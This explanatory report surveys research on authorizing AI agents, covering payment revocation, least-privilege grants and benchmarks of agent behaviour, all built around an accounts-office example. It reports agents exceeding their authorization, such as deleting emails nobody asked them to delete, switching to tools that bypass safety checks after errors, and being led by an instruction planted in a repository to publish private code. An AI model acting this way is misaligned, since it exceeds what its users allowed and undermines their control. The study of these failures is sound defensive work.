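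Their system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the approved action, the user's confirmation and the number of permitted uses, b. A second request under the same confirmation finds this record and cannot create another. Each use goes from *issued* to *prepared* to *committed*. The preparation step can succeed only once, even if several agents try at the same moment, and it fixes the identifier for every later attempt. This gives a chain of limits:

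effects ≤ uses started ≤ uses issued ≤ b

The company's ledger can guarantee the second and third inequalities by itself, but the first holds only if the receiving service recognises the identifier. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software a total of 12,000 times, at twelve points, and found duplicate effects only when the service did not recognise repeats. A second version, which kept the details on the server and gave the agent only a reference to them, was equally safe, so the protection came from the lasting record rather than the form of the token.

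### When the agent makes a new plan

Duplicate detection relies on a program retrying with the same request and the same identifier. After a timeout, an agent may instead make a new plan. It could call `pay_supplier` with a new identifier, split the €400 into two payments, or switch to another tool. The bank would treat these as different requests, so it may carry out each of them.

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat an action in this way. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions and made every outcome uncertain. In 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a delegation or restart. Repeats should be much rarer in ordinary work, where most outcomes are not uncertain. With single-use tokens, the system issued a new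 token for all 4,036 repeated requests, while CapLease issued none.

The identifier therefore has to come from software that can detect when a new call is the old action in another form. With rules written for each tool, CapLease reduced the share of equivalent calls that were treated as new from 13.9% to 0.9%, and it never treated two different actions as the same in the test. Such rules still wouldn't match two payments of €200 to one of €400, so for invoices the company can use the invoice number as the identifier. While the outcome of a payment for invoice 2088 is unknown, the enforcement point should refuse any other payment towards that invoice, whatever the amount or the tool.

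### The €400 payment times out

Suppose the €250 payment has gone through, the manager has approved the €400 payment, and the assistant tries to pay it just before noon.

| Time | Event | Recorded outcome | The €400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:58:00 | The decision point permits the payment | Not sent | Reserved |
| 11:58:01 | The enforcement point saves a record of the attempt and sends it as P-2088 | Sent | Reserved |
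| 11:58:31 | The bank has not replied, and the request times out | Unknown | Reserved |
| 12:00:00 | The company ends the grant | Unknown | Reserved |
| 12:00:05 | The assistant tries to pay again, and the decision point refuses | Unknown | Reserved |
| 12:01:00 | The enforcement point asks the bank about P-2088 | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |

If permission is revoked while the outcome of a purchase is unknown, the agent can't retry the purchase, but the first request may still have succeeded. Recording the payment as failed would therefore be a guess. This follows Zhou and Zhang's treatment of purchases with unknown outcomes.

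The €400 has to stay reserved even though the assistant can no longer pay anyone. The company might issue a linked new grant that afternoon, with €350 left for the day. If the decision point had released the €400, it would show €750 available and could permit the €450 invoice. If the bank had already made the first payment, the day's total would then be €1,100. Staff also need to see "outcome unknown" beside the €400 invoice, or a clerk may pay it by hand.

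Xu and colleagues' recovery rule would handle this case differently. CapLease lets a revocation stop an action only before the preparation step, so it would send P-2088 again after noon. The repeat is harmless if the bank has already paid, because the bank returns its earlier result. But if the first request never arrived, the repeat makes the payment after the company has revoked the grant. *AID-Guard* permits either a query or an exact repeat when an outcome is uncertain, but only the query is safe after revocation.

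To ask about the payment, the enforcement point needs a credential that still works. If the company cancels all its bank access at noon, it also loses the means of finding out what happened. A separate credential that can only read payment status avoids this. What happens next depends on the bank's answer:

- **Paid:** The decision point moves the €400 from reserved to spent. The contract should treat the payment as authorized because the enforcement point submitted it before noon, even if the bank executed it later.
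- **Rejected:** The decision point releases the €400. The invoice is unpaid, and a member of staff or an agent with a new grant can deal with it.
- **Still processing:** The €400 stays reserved. The company can ask the bank to cancel, but it must wait for confirmation that the cancellation worked.
- **No record:** The €400 stays reserved because the request may still be on its way. The company can ask the bank to block P-2088, or wait until the bank can guarantee that it will no longer accept it.

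Services differ in whether they can cancel a request, detect duplicates or report an outcome, so some banks may be unable to confirm whether a payment went through. Someone then has to check the account statement. Zhou and Zhang note that holding money indefinitely can block useful work, so the contract should specify who settles such cases and how long they have. AADP's single report will already have recorded a timeout, so the final outcome needs a separate entry.

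### Establishing that nothing is still on its way

The company may have many actions under way at noon, some of them in systems run by others. Suppose it cancels the assistant's task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the token and sees the program exit. A message already in another agent's queue can still lead to a payment. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing that this can no longer happen. They call the result root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the source of authority that has ended. It works in six steps:

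1. A central ledger ends the current version of the authority, prevents anyone from issuing more under it, and fixes the list of systems and unfinished messages to check.
2. The protocol finds all work that relies on the ended authority. Work with another sufficient source can continue after an explicit transfer to it.
3. Each system that can produce an effect installs a fence, which refuses any later action under the old authority. The system also issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted before the fence.
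4. The protocol matches every message sent between systems with a single ending: accepted, refused at a fence, or expired.
5. Each system signs a statement of what it has closed and what remains open.
6. A verifier combines the statements and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The fence is necessary because ending the authority centrally doesn't stop every system at once. If the bank accepts a payment at 12:00:02 and installs its fence at 12:00:05, the final statement has to include that payment because it was accepted before the fence. The message count catches messages still travelling between systems, which can happen even when the sender reports that it has nothing left to send and the receiver reports that it has received nothing.

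The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The list must include every system the work can reach, and every effect must pass through a fence. Each piece of work must record which authority it relies on, and no record may be lost in a crash. The systems must also eventually respond, or the answer can never become "quiescent". If a bank offers no way to query a request, block it or make it expire, the answer stays "indeterminate" however long the company waits. Zhu and Wang explain that no better protocol could avoid this, because a bank that has dropped a request can look exactly the same from outside as one that is about to carry it out.

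All 17 test cases of the protocol, run on one computer, ended as expected. Neither cancelling the task, tried in two cases, nor ending the authority without a fence stopped a late action. With the fence, the system refused the same action in both cases, as well as after a restart and when a second program was working from old information. A separate checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately altered records. The tests show that the fence works where one exists, but no outside service took part, so they don't show that banks or other providers would install one.

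Even after the verifier returns "quiescent", other work may continue under other grants, and payments accepted before the fence remain in effect unless somebody arranges a refund. For the accounts office, the verifier could not return "quiescent" while the outcome of P-2088 was unknown.

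## Keeping the grant as small as the task allows

The clerk's three invoices total €1,100, which the assistant can pay over two days under the daily limit. If the company's grant runs for 30 days, the assistant could pay out up to €30,000. Each payment could pass a correct check, so nobody could tell from the log that the grant was too large. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over a grant's lifetime.

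Excess authority of this kind is common. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. They also describe a coding assistant that holds an older type of GitHub token and can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A read-only token for the one repository would have prevented this, but the agent could not have used it for the user's next task, fixing a failing build.

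The authorization states make a small grant practical. If the contract had no way to mark a permission as not yet granted, the company would have to authorize payments above €300 in advance, in case the assistant ever needed to make one. The contract also needs a state for partial permission, because otherwise the company could only allow no payments or unlimited ones. To keep the grant small, each permission has to end when the reason for it ends, or permissions from finished tasks pile up.

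### Five levels at which to limit authority

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels of least privilege. In the accounts office they might look like this:

| Level | Example of a limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | The assistant never sees the tool that changes bank details | Any use of the tools it does see |
| Calls | `pay_supplier` works only while a payment task is open | A payment to the wrong supplier during that task |
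| Arguments | Only listed suppliers, and only up to a set amount | Whatever information the tools send back |
| Data returned | An invoice search leaves out bank account numbers | Passing the remaining data to another agent |
| Delegation | A sub-agent that writes reports gets no payment tool | Whatever the sub-agent may still do |

Keeping a grant small includes limiting the data that tools return, which designers can easily overlook because reading seems harmless. The payment server can find the bank account from the supplier's record number, so the assistant never needs to see the account number. If the account number never reaches the model, it cannot end up in the model's notes or in an email, and the company has less to clean up when it revokes the grant.

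### Finding a small grant

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) computes the grant from the agent's plan. It starts from OAuth scopes, each of which groups calls that a service allows together, and arranges them in a hierarchy where a scope that covers more calls than another counts as broader and more sensitive. The agent submits a plan, and an integer linear program (an optimisation over whole-number choices) finds the minimal set of permissions that covers every call in it. The user approves any permissions they have not already granted. MiniScope then checks each call mechanically and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

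Suppose the accounting service has one scope for reading invoices, one for reading and editing them, and one for making payments. A plan to open the €250 invoice and pay it needs the reading and payment scopes. An assistant given the editing scope instead of the reading scope could also finish the task, but it could change the invoice before paying it.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open models 20–34%. The paper dates from December 2025, so newer models might do better, but a solver doesn't depend on a model's judgement. MiniScope also revealed that six real connectors had more permissions than they needed. It added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation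 rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

MiniScope can only be as precise as the scopes it works with. If the bank has a single scope for payments, the smallest set of scopes that allows a €250 payment also allows a €4,000 payment. Zhu and colleagues accept this as a trade-off between precision and the burden on the user.

Progent, a system from 2025, lets developers write rules that set conditions on the arguments of each tool call. It can narrow the policy automatically, but Zhou and Zhang note that expanding it requires approval. For example, once the assistant has read today's three invoices, such a system could limit `pay_supplier` to the three suppliers who sent them without asking anyone, but adding a fourth would need a person's consent. This makes sense because a mistaken expansion may send money to a thief, which is worse than the delayed payment a mistaken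 narrowing would cause.

A third approach starts the agent with no permissions. *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, a guide from the open-source authorization system OpenFGA, attaches permissions to a task. When the task starts, the application writes a short record for each tool the task may call, or for one resource within a tool, such as a single messaging channel. A permission can expire after ten minutes or after two calls. The check can also require that the calling agent is the one assigned to the task, so another agent cannot use the task's permissions. Sub-agents also start with no permissions, and are assigned either the same task or a new one with fewer permissions. When the task ends, the application deletes its records.

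For the accounts assistant, this design needs a few additions:

- The guide's conditions cover time and number of calls, so the company would have to write one for amounts.
- The application supplies the current call count with each query, so it has to reserve each use first, just as the decision point reserves money from the daily limit.
- As with revoked grants, the company should keep a record of a finished task's permissions after they end.

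OpenFGA also lets users extend a permission to a whole session, or to every task an agent carries out. If the clerk chooses "always allow", the permission belongs to the agent, and deleting the records of a finished task won't remove it. Such permissions need their own expiry date or a regular review.

### When there is no single smallest grant

A solver like MiniScope's returns one set of permissions as the minimum, but sometimes several sets qualify equally. Suppose the assistant only has to read invoice 2088, and the accounting service offers two permissions that would allow it. "Invoice editor" allows reading and changing invoices, which creates a risk of fraud. "Ledger reader" allows reading invoices, salaries and contracts but not changing anything, which creates a risk of leaking salaries. Neither permission contains the other, and the company can't determine which risk matters more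 by counting operations.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measures how often this happens. Let T be the operations a task needs and A(F) all the operations that a set of permissions F allows. F is sufficient if

T ⊆ A(F)

and minimal if no other sufficient set allows only a part of what F allows. A task can have several minimal sets, each allowing something that the others don't. Xu applied these definitions to the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, had more than one minimal set, depending on the type of authorization. For Google the figure was 3.2%, which fits with its more finely divided scopes.

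Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often working agents encounter the problem. A third collection of 1,500 tasks had no such cases, mostly because its specifications described how to log in but not how much authority a login grants.

The real examples resemble the invented one. An agent can read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. One covers 286 methods, 144 of which change something, and the other covers 565 methods, 61 of which change something. The first covers fewer methods overall, but the second covers fewer that make changes. Xu compared grants on four measures: operations, changes, services reached and access to administrative functions. Which grant was smaller depended on the measure for 28.7% of the competing Google pairs, and for 15.7–23.4% of the pairs in Microsoft's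 two main types of authorization.

Privilege ratings can hide such differences. Microsoft rates almost every permission from 1 to 4, and it gives a 4 to two permissions that are each minimal for the same task, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. In the two main types of authorization, 67.4% and 74.4% of competing minimal pairs had equal ratings. But about 61% of pairs in which one grant contained the other also had equal ratings, so part of the problem is that four levels are too few.

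The contract should therefore record the choice as well as the grant, and Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves it. For the invented case, the record might be:

```
"grant_choice": {
  "task": "read invoice 2088",
  "chosen": "ledger_reader",
  "also_sufficient": ["invoice_editor"],
  "compared": {
    "ledger_reader":  {"operations": 40, "changes": 0, "services": 3, "admin": false},
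    "invoice_editor": {"operations": 12, "changes": 7, "services": 1, "admin": false}
  },
  "reason": "no ability to change invoices",
  "approved_by": "finance_manager"
}
```

If salaries leak later, a reviewer can see from the record that the company accepted this risk to avoid another. Without that record, a reviewer who saw "least privilege" in the log might conclude that no alternative existed.

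The company may also be able to avoid choosing between the two permissions. Both cover every operation the task needs, so a permission limited to their overlap would be smaller than either and still sufficient. Only the service's vendor can add that permission to its catalogue, but the company's enforcement point can apply the same limit to each call, though only if the assistant can't use the broad credential directly.

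An agent should not decide by itself how small a grant should be. Xu offered six frontier models both minimal and larger grants and told them to take the one with the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% they chose a grant that another option matched or beat on all four measures. The models would therefore look nearly perfect if they were scored only on how often they chose a minimal grant.

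Xu's result supports asking for permissions as they are needed. In 23,448 synthetic Google workflows, Xu took the narrowest sufficient permission at each step. In 98.8–99.5% of them, the permissions collected by the end were also minimal for the whole workflow. A company that grants authority one step at a time would therefore seldom grant more in total than it would have in advance, at least with scopes like Google's.

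### Choosing the plan before the permissions

All of this assumes the plan is settled, but an agent can often do the same job in several ways. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a perfect solver will grant too much if it starts from a needlessly intrusive plan.

The €250 invoice has a trading name that two suppliers share. To tell them apart, the assistant could look up the invoice's registration number in the supplier list, which the company lets it read, or upload the invoice to an outside service that identifies businesses. The second plan needs permission to send invoices outside the company, so a solver given only this plan will correctly include that permission in the minimum.

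Zhou and Zhang therefore put the choice of plan first. If G is the authority in the current grant, the planner should look for a plan π with

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve the goal g with quality at least q, and A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires. Without the quality threshold, the plan that needs the least authority would always be to do nothing. If no adequate plan fits within the grant, the system can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the task.

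A planner that follows this rule may split the €400 invoice because smaller payments need no approval, which is another reason to apply the €300 threshold to the whole invoice.

An agent may also need some access before it can compare plans. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing in stages. The company could first let the assistant read the invoices and supplier list, then grant payment authority once it has a plan. Reading usually takes less authority than carrying out the plan, so a misled assistant could do less damage in the first stage.

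### How agents choose among tools

Even within a suitable grant, an agent may use a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench to measure this. Each of its 544 scenarios has six tools that can each complete the task. Three have ordinary privileges and three have more, for example because they skip validation or affect every user. The ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to privilege. An agent fails if it uses a more powerful tool within five turns while an ordinary one remains untried.

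Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. All of these models are older than today's leading ones.

Errors caused much of the behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Qwen3.5-397B used tools that bypassed safety checks in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered them, compared with 13.1% for tools that affected more people or resources than necessary. After an error, an agent may therefore be more likely to use a payment tool that skips approval than one that reaches more suppliers.

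General safety training did not fix this. One small model's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% after it was trained to refuse harmful requests, while another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. These tasks are not harmful, so a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has no obvious reason to choose differently. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities.

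Yang and colleagues removed any scenario where the difference in privilege was ambiguous, so the remaining scenarios are the easy cases, and the failures occurred when a better answer clearly existed.

### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

Most companies can't retrain a model but can label its tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In other runs, they told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error, either with or without the notes. Nothing enforced the labels or the instruction.

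The first call to each ordinary tool failed and a second call succeeded, so the agent could always finish without a more powerful tool. In the table, "too early" means the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. "Safe" means it finished the task without using a more powerful tool. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Too early: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction | Safe: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction |
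|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
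| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Labels alone reduced early use of powerful tools on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost no room to improve, but they did much less to increase safe completion. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool after an error and succeeded. The benchmark's original measure would have counted the run with labels alone as an improvement, even though the labels only delayed the use of the powerful tool.

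The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with response times in the same format, no model chose powerful tools early significantly less often, and two did so significantly more often. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone produced more safe completions than the combination. Llama-3.1-8B got worse at finishing the task, partly because it called tools that didn't exist.

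In the benchmark, an error means nothing has happened, so the advice to retry doesn't suit a payment whose outcome is unknown. The labels should come from the company's reviewed tool descriptions. Because these models often used a powerful tool despite the labels, it's safer not to offer them powerful tools that the task doesn't need.

### Charging for authority while the agent holds it

Labels describe a tool's power at the time it is chosen. *Elastic least privilege*, a proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, gives agents a refilling budget for extra authority and deducts from it even when an agent holds that authority without using it. The agent keeps a small baseline of authority that doesn't draw on the budget. It can lease more within the envelope, an outer boundary set by its owner. A ceiling forbids certain combinations altogether, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel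 to the outside, which together let an attacker steal information by planting an instruction.

While the agent holds extra authority, its budget falls at the rate

ρ = s × Σ h·w

where w is the power of each extra permission, h rises with repeated requests, and s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. With two of the three dangerous properties present, s is 3. In the worked example, reading has power 1 and writing 3. An agent that fixes a failing build reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then holds both permissions for six minutes at 14 units a minute, and gives them back. This costs 93 units. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

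The ceiling depends on what the agent has already seen. An agent that has read private code during a session can't publish to a public repository, even after giving up its permission to read that code, because the code may remain in its context. In the example, this rule stops an attacker from publishing stolen code, and the budget limits how many private repositories the agent can read.

These figures come from an illustrative simulation and don't show how a real agent would behave. The tool-label experiment tested only part of the idea, showing agents the costs without enforcing a budget, and this mostly changed the order in which they tried tools. Whether an enforced budget would do more is unknown. A budget measured in minutes also suits payments poorly, because an agent can send €1,000 in a second. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their budget limits exposure, not harm, and recommend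 approval for each use, or a ban, where nobody can undo the damage.

### What a smaller grant costs

Surapani and colleagues call for evaluations of limits on authority to measure false denials, the burden on users and delay. A company can estimate most of these by replaying past work under a proposed grant.

Suppose the accounts office replays last month's 100 invoices. Lowering the approval threshold from €300 to €200 would interrupt the finance manager 45 times instead of 20. The largest payment without approval would fall by €100, but the assistant could still send €1,000 a day in small payments that nobody reviews. Lowering the daily limit to €600 would cut that total by 40% and affect only days when the assistant has more than €600 to pay. If the log contains no `http_request` calls, removing that tool would disrupt none of the assistant's usual work and would eliminate one way to reach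 the company's bank token. The office should therefore start by removing unused authority and consider the approval threshold last.

Software checks rarely cause much delay. MiniScope adds a few percent to the running time, or a few seconds on a one-minute task, while a manager may take hours to answer. But even a fast check can stop useful work. In the label experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios without help, usually because it stopped after three temporary errors and reported them. An accounts office might prefer this to an assistant that works around the errors, but someone would still have to finish the work.

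Restraint doesn't always make an agent less useful. With the least-privilege instruction alone, the same model completed 32.0% of scenarios, and the share in which it ever used a powerful tool fell from 7.9% to 2.0%. The instruction described what the model could still do after an error, which a bare refusal does not.

False refusals can also lead people to loosen the limit that caused them. A finance manager who has to approve every routine invoice may raise the threshold to €5,000 to avoid the interruptions, which leaves the company with a wider grant than if it had started at €500. Regular reviews can widen or narrow the grant as needed. Under Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, permissions that an agent repeatedly has to lease become candidates for its baseline, and baseline permissions that it hasn't used for some time become candidates for removal. The owner decides in each case, because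 frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission but not that holding it all the time is safe.

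## What agents do with authorization information

When the decision point refuses the €400 payment, the enforcement point blocks it and the assistant goes on working. Its next step depends on what it has read, which includes the clerk's request, the refusal, earlier tool results and perhaps its notes from the morning. It may ask the finance manager, turn to another invoice or look for a way around the refusal. If the manager approves, the assistant has to remember that invoice 2088 still needs paying.

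Four studies from 2026 tested how agents handle authorization information, and two of them seem to contradict each other. In one, agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs, while in the other they carried out none of the 300 actions that a user had rejected.

### Limits that nobody states

AuthorizationBench, the benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measures whether agents stay within an instruction when nothing forces them to. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than it was authorized to do. In the paper's opening example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them while preparing the list. She loses nothing important, but she never asked the agent to do this, and the benchmark counts such an action as a violation whether or not it does harm.

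Each task in the benchmark has a list of actions that would exceed the instruction, but the agent never sees it. No access control blocks those actions, and the agent can always finish the task without them. The agent can also ask questions of the principal, played by another model, who refuses anything outside the scope but doesn't volunteer what the limits are. The benchmark tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (programs that run the model's loop), for a total of 24 setups and 6,864 runs.

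The overall rate of unauthorized action was 19.2%, ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best setup to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Extra reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% also included an unauthorized action, so completing the task does not show that the agent followed its instructions.

In 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks, agents exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when they encountered planted instructions (17.6%). Ordinary pressures include an urgent item next to the ones the user asked about, an old instruction that no longer applies, and a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In the accounts office, the assistant might find an overdue invoice beside today's three and pay it too. A defence that checks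 only for planted instructions would miss this kind of error.

Agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the principal a question before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of runs in which they did not. This is only an association, since runs with questions may differ from the others in ways that also make them safer. In 214 of the 313 unauthorized runs that included a question, the agent asked its first question only after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it. Unlike a busy finance manager, the simulated principal also answers immediately and never approves too much.

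Every task contains some pressure to overstep, so the 19.2% does not estimate the rate in ordinary office work. The figure may also miss violations, because the benchmark counts only the actions on its lists. Runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns. A smaller test repeated 30 tasks three times in each setup. Single runs finished the task without a violation 75.7% of the time, but all three runs did so in only 63.6% of cases. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that an agent will reliably finish a task without a violation.

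According to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

### Explicit approvals and refusals

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do after a user approves or rejects a proposed action. Its 100 situations were built from an online shop's customer-service tools, such as those for cancelling an order or changing an address. Each model ran each situation twice, once after approval and once after rejection. The tools executed whatever the model called, with no separate check against the user's answer.

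| Model | Approved actions completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The seven unfinished approvals had several causes. GPT-6.1-Sol once confused the address on a customer's profile with the one on an order. In another case, it cancelled one order but asked again about a second that the user had already approved. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost track of an approved exchange when the conversation moved on before the exchange was done. At least one of the seven was defensible, because GPT-6.1-Sol had found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it.

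Refusing is easier than completing approved work, since an agent that did nothing would refuse correctly every time but complete none of the approved actions. To finish approved work, an agent has to keep track of the exact action, its details and what remains to be done. Agents left the work unfinished in 68 of 3,300 further runs, all of which had approvals. One version of the prompt added a ledger of what the user had agreed to and what was complete. With it, all three models finished all 150 of their runs, but they had made so few mistakes on those tasks without it that the improvement could be chance.

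The software around the model can also fail to carry out approved actions. After a pause in workflows with parallel branches, the agent framework CrewAI failed to resume 336 of 672 approved actions, although it had saved the approvals. Another framework, Agno, carried out a bank transfer after the user had withdrawn approval for it in a message and approved a different one. This happened in all four test cases with each of the three models, because Agno acted on the stored confirmation before it processed the new message. Deng and colleagues also replayed 59 public workflows from the automation tool n8n without calling a model, and four of them carried out the protected action after the user had chosen "Reject". Three of the four never checked the user's answer, and the other recorded the rejected item as approved.

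### Why 19.2% and zero are compatible

Neither study had a gate that stopped unauthorized calls, so better enforcement can't explain the zero. The main difference is what the agents knew. In the shop, the user had just rejected a particular action. AuthorizationBench excluded any text that would reveal the limit, so the agent had to infer it from the instruction and the circumstances. Deng and colleagues checked whether the rejected action happened, while AuthorizationBench counted any listed overstep at any point in the run.

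Pressure alone is an unlikely explanation. When Deng and colleagues repeated six of their situations with added pressures, such as an urgent shipment or an earlier, broader consent, all 72 refusals held.

Other differences between the two studies could still explain part of the gap. They have no model in common, and one covers ten fields of work while the other covers a single shop. Zero in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% for each model. Agents probably follow a stated refusal much better than they infer an unstated limit, but neither study establishes this. Rerunning AuthorizationBench with each limit written into the instruction would test it directly.

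The closest existing evidence is Santos-Grueiro's comparison. A notice that permission had changed prevented nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized completions but fewer than half of a small Qwen model's.

This is a reason for the accounts office to state a task's limits at the start. The office could instruct the assistant to pay these three invoices, each in a single payment, and not to pay anything else or edit supplier records. This takes one sentence and doesn't reveal the €300 threshold, but the decision point still has to check every call.

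### Whether the agent can keep the record itself

An agent that works all day can't reread everything that has happened, so many systems let the model keep notes. Choi and colleagues tested whether such notes can hold the authorization state. Two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, received 64 events, including new grants and revocations, in batches of eight. After each batch, the model rewrote its notes, then saw only those notes and the next eight events. The test ended with one more revocation and a question about whether a certain agent could still act.

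The cases came in pairs with the same final revocation and question but opposite correct answers. In one history, the agent had another source of authority that survived. In the other, that source had already ended through direct revocation, a cascade from an earlier grant, or expiry. A model scored only if it answered both cases in a pair correctly, so always answering "deny" would score zero and random guessing about 8 of 32. For comparison, the same models answered from the full list of events and from an exact ledger of the grants in force before the final revocation.

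| Model | How the other source had ended | Own notes | Full history | Exact ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Revocation | 24 of 32 | 29 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Qwen3.6 | Cascade | 19 of 32 | 30 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Qwen3.6 | Expiry | 14 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Gemma 4 | Revocation | 28 of 32 | 27 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| Gemma 4 | Cascade | 18 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Gemma 4 | Expiry | 15 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 29 of 32 |

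Qwen3.6 solved 57 of 96 pairs from its own notes, 90 from the full history and 94 from the ledger. Gemma 4 solved 61, 86 and 88. The notes could hold 1,024 tokens and the largest exact ledger needed 833, so lack of space does not explain the lower scores from notes.

To see what had gone wrong, Choi and colleagues used ordinary software to work out answers from the saved notes. Qwen3.6's notes often lacked what was needed for a correct result, as in 19 of the 32 expiry pairs. Gemma 4 never wrote valid notes for both halves of a cascade pair. It sometimes kept a grant but dropped the earlier grant it depended on. Its expiry notes were good enough in 30 of 32 pairs, but the model answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. Improving the notes would therefore fix only part of the problem, because the model can also misapply a sufficient record.

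The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the prompt described the ledger as complete but warned that the notes might have gaps, which could have affected the answers. Both models are also much smaller than the leading ones, and Choi and colleagues did not test whether a leading model keeps better notes. They did test GPT-5.6 Sol, but on a different set of 32 pairs and without asking it to keep notes. It solved 30 from the full history and none from a 256-token extract, in which the two halves of each pair looked identical. Software that shortens an agent's history to save space can therefore remove the one event that a permission depends on.

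A tool for checking authority helps only if the model calls it. In another test, Qwen3.6 could call a tool that returned the correct current decision. It solved all 32 pairs with its reasoning mode off, but only 12 with it on. With reasoning on, it called the tool in 24 of 64 cases and was right in all 24, but answered from a summary in the other 40. For the accounts assistant, the enforcement point should check authority before each payment, whether or not the model has called the tool.

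An outside check that can block actions also limits the damage when an agent is wrong about its authorization. Qwen3.6 attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two groups of 128 cases. All eight took effect where the check was only advisory, and none did where a gate could block them. The gate did not improve the model's judgement; Qwen3.6 got no pair fully right in either group.

### Notices, and claims of permission

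In the fourth study, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) added a notice to the login screen of a working server, prohibiting automated access and asking any AI agent to disconnect and report the notice to its operator. The agents had valid credentials and a harmless task, checking how much disk space was free, so they could ignore the notice.

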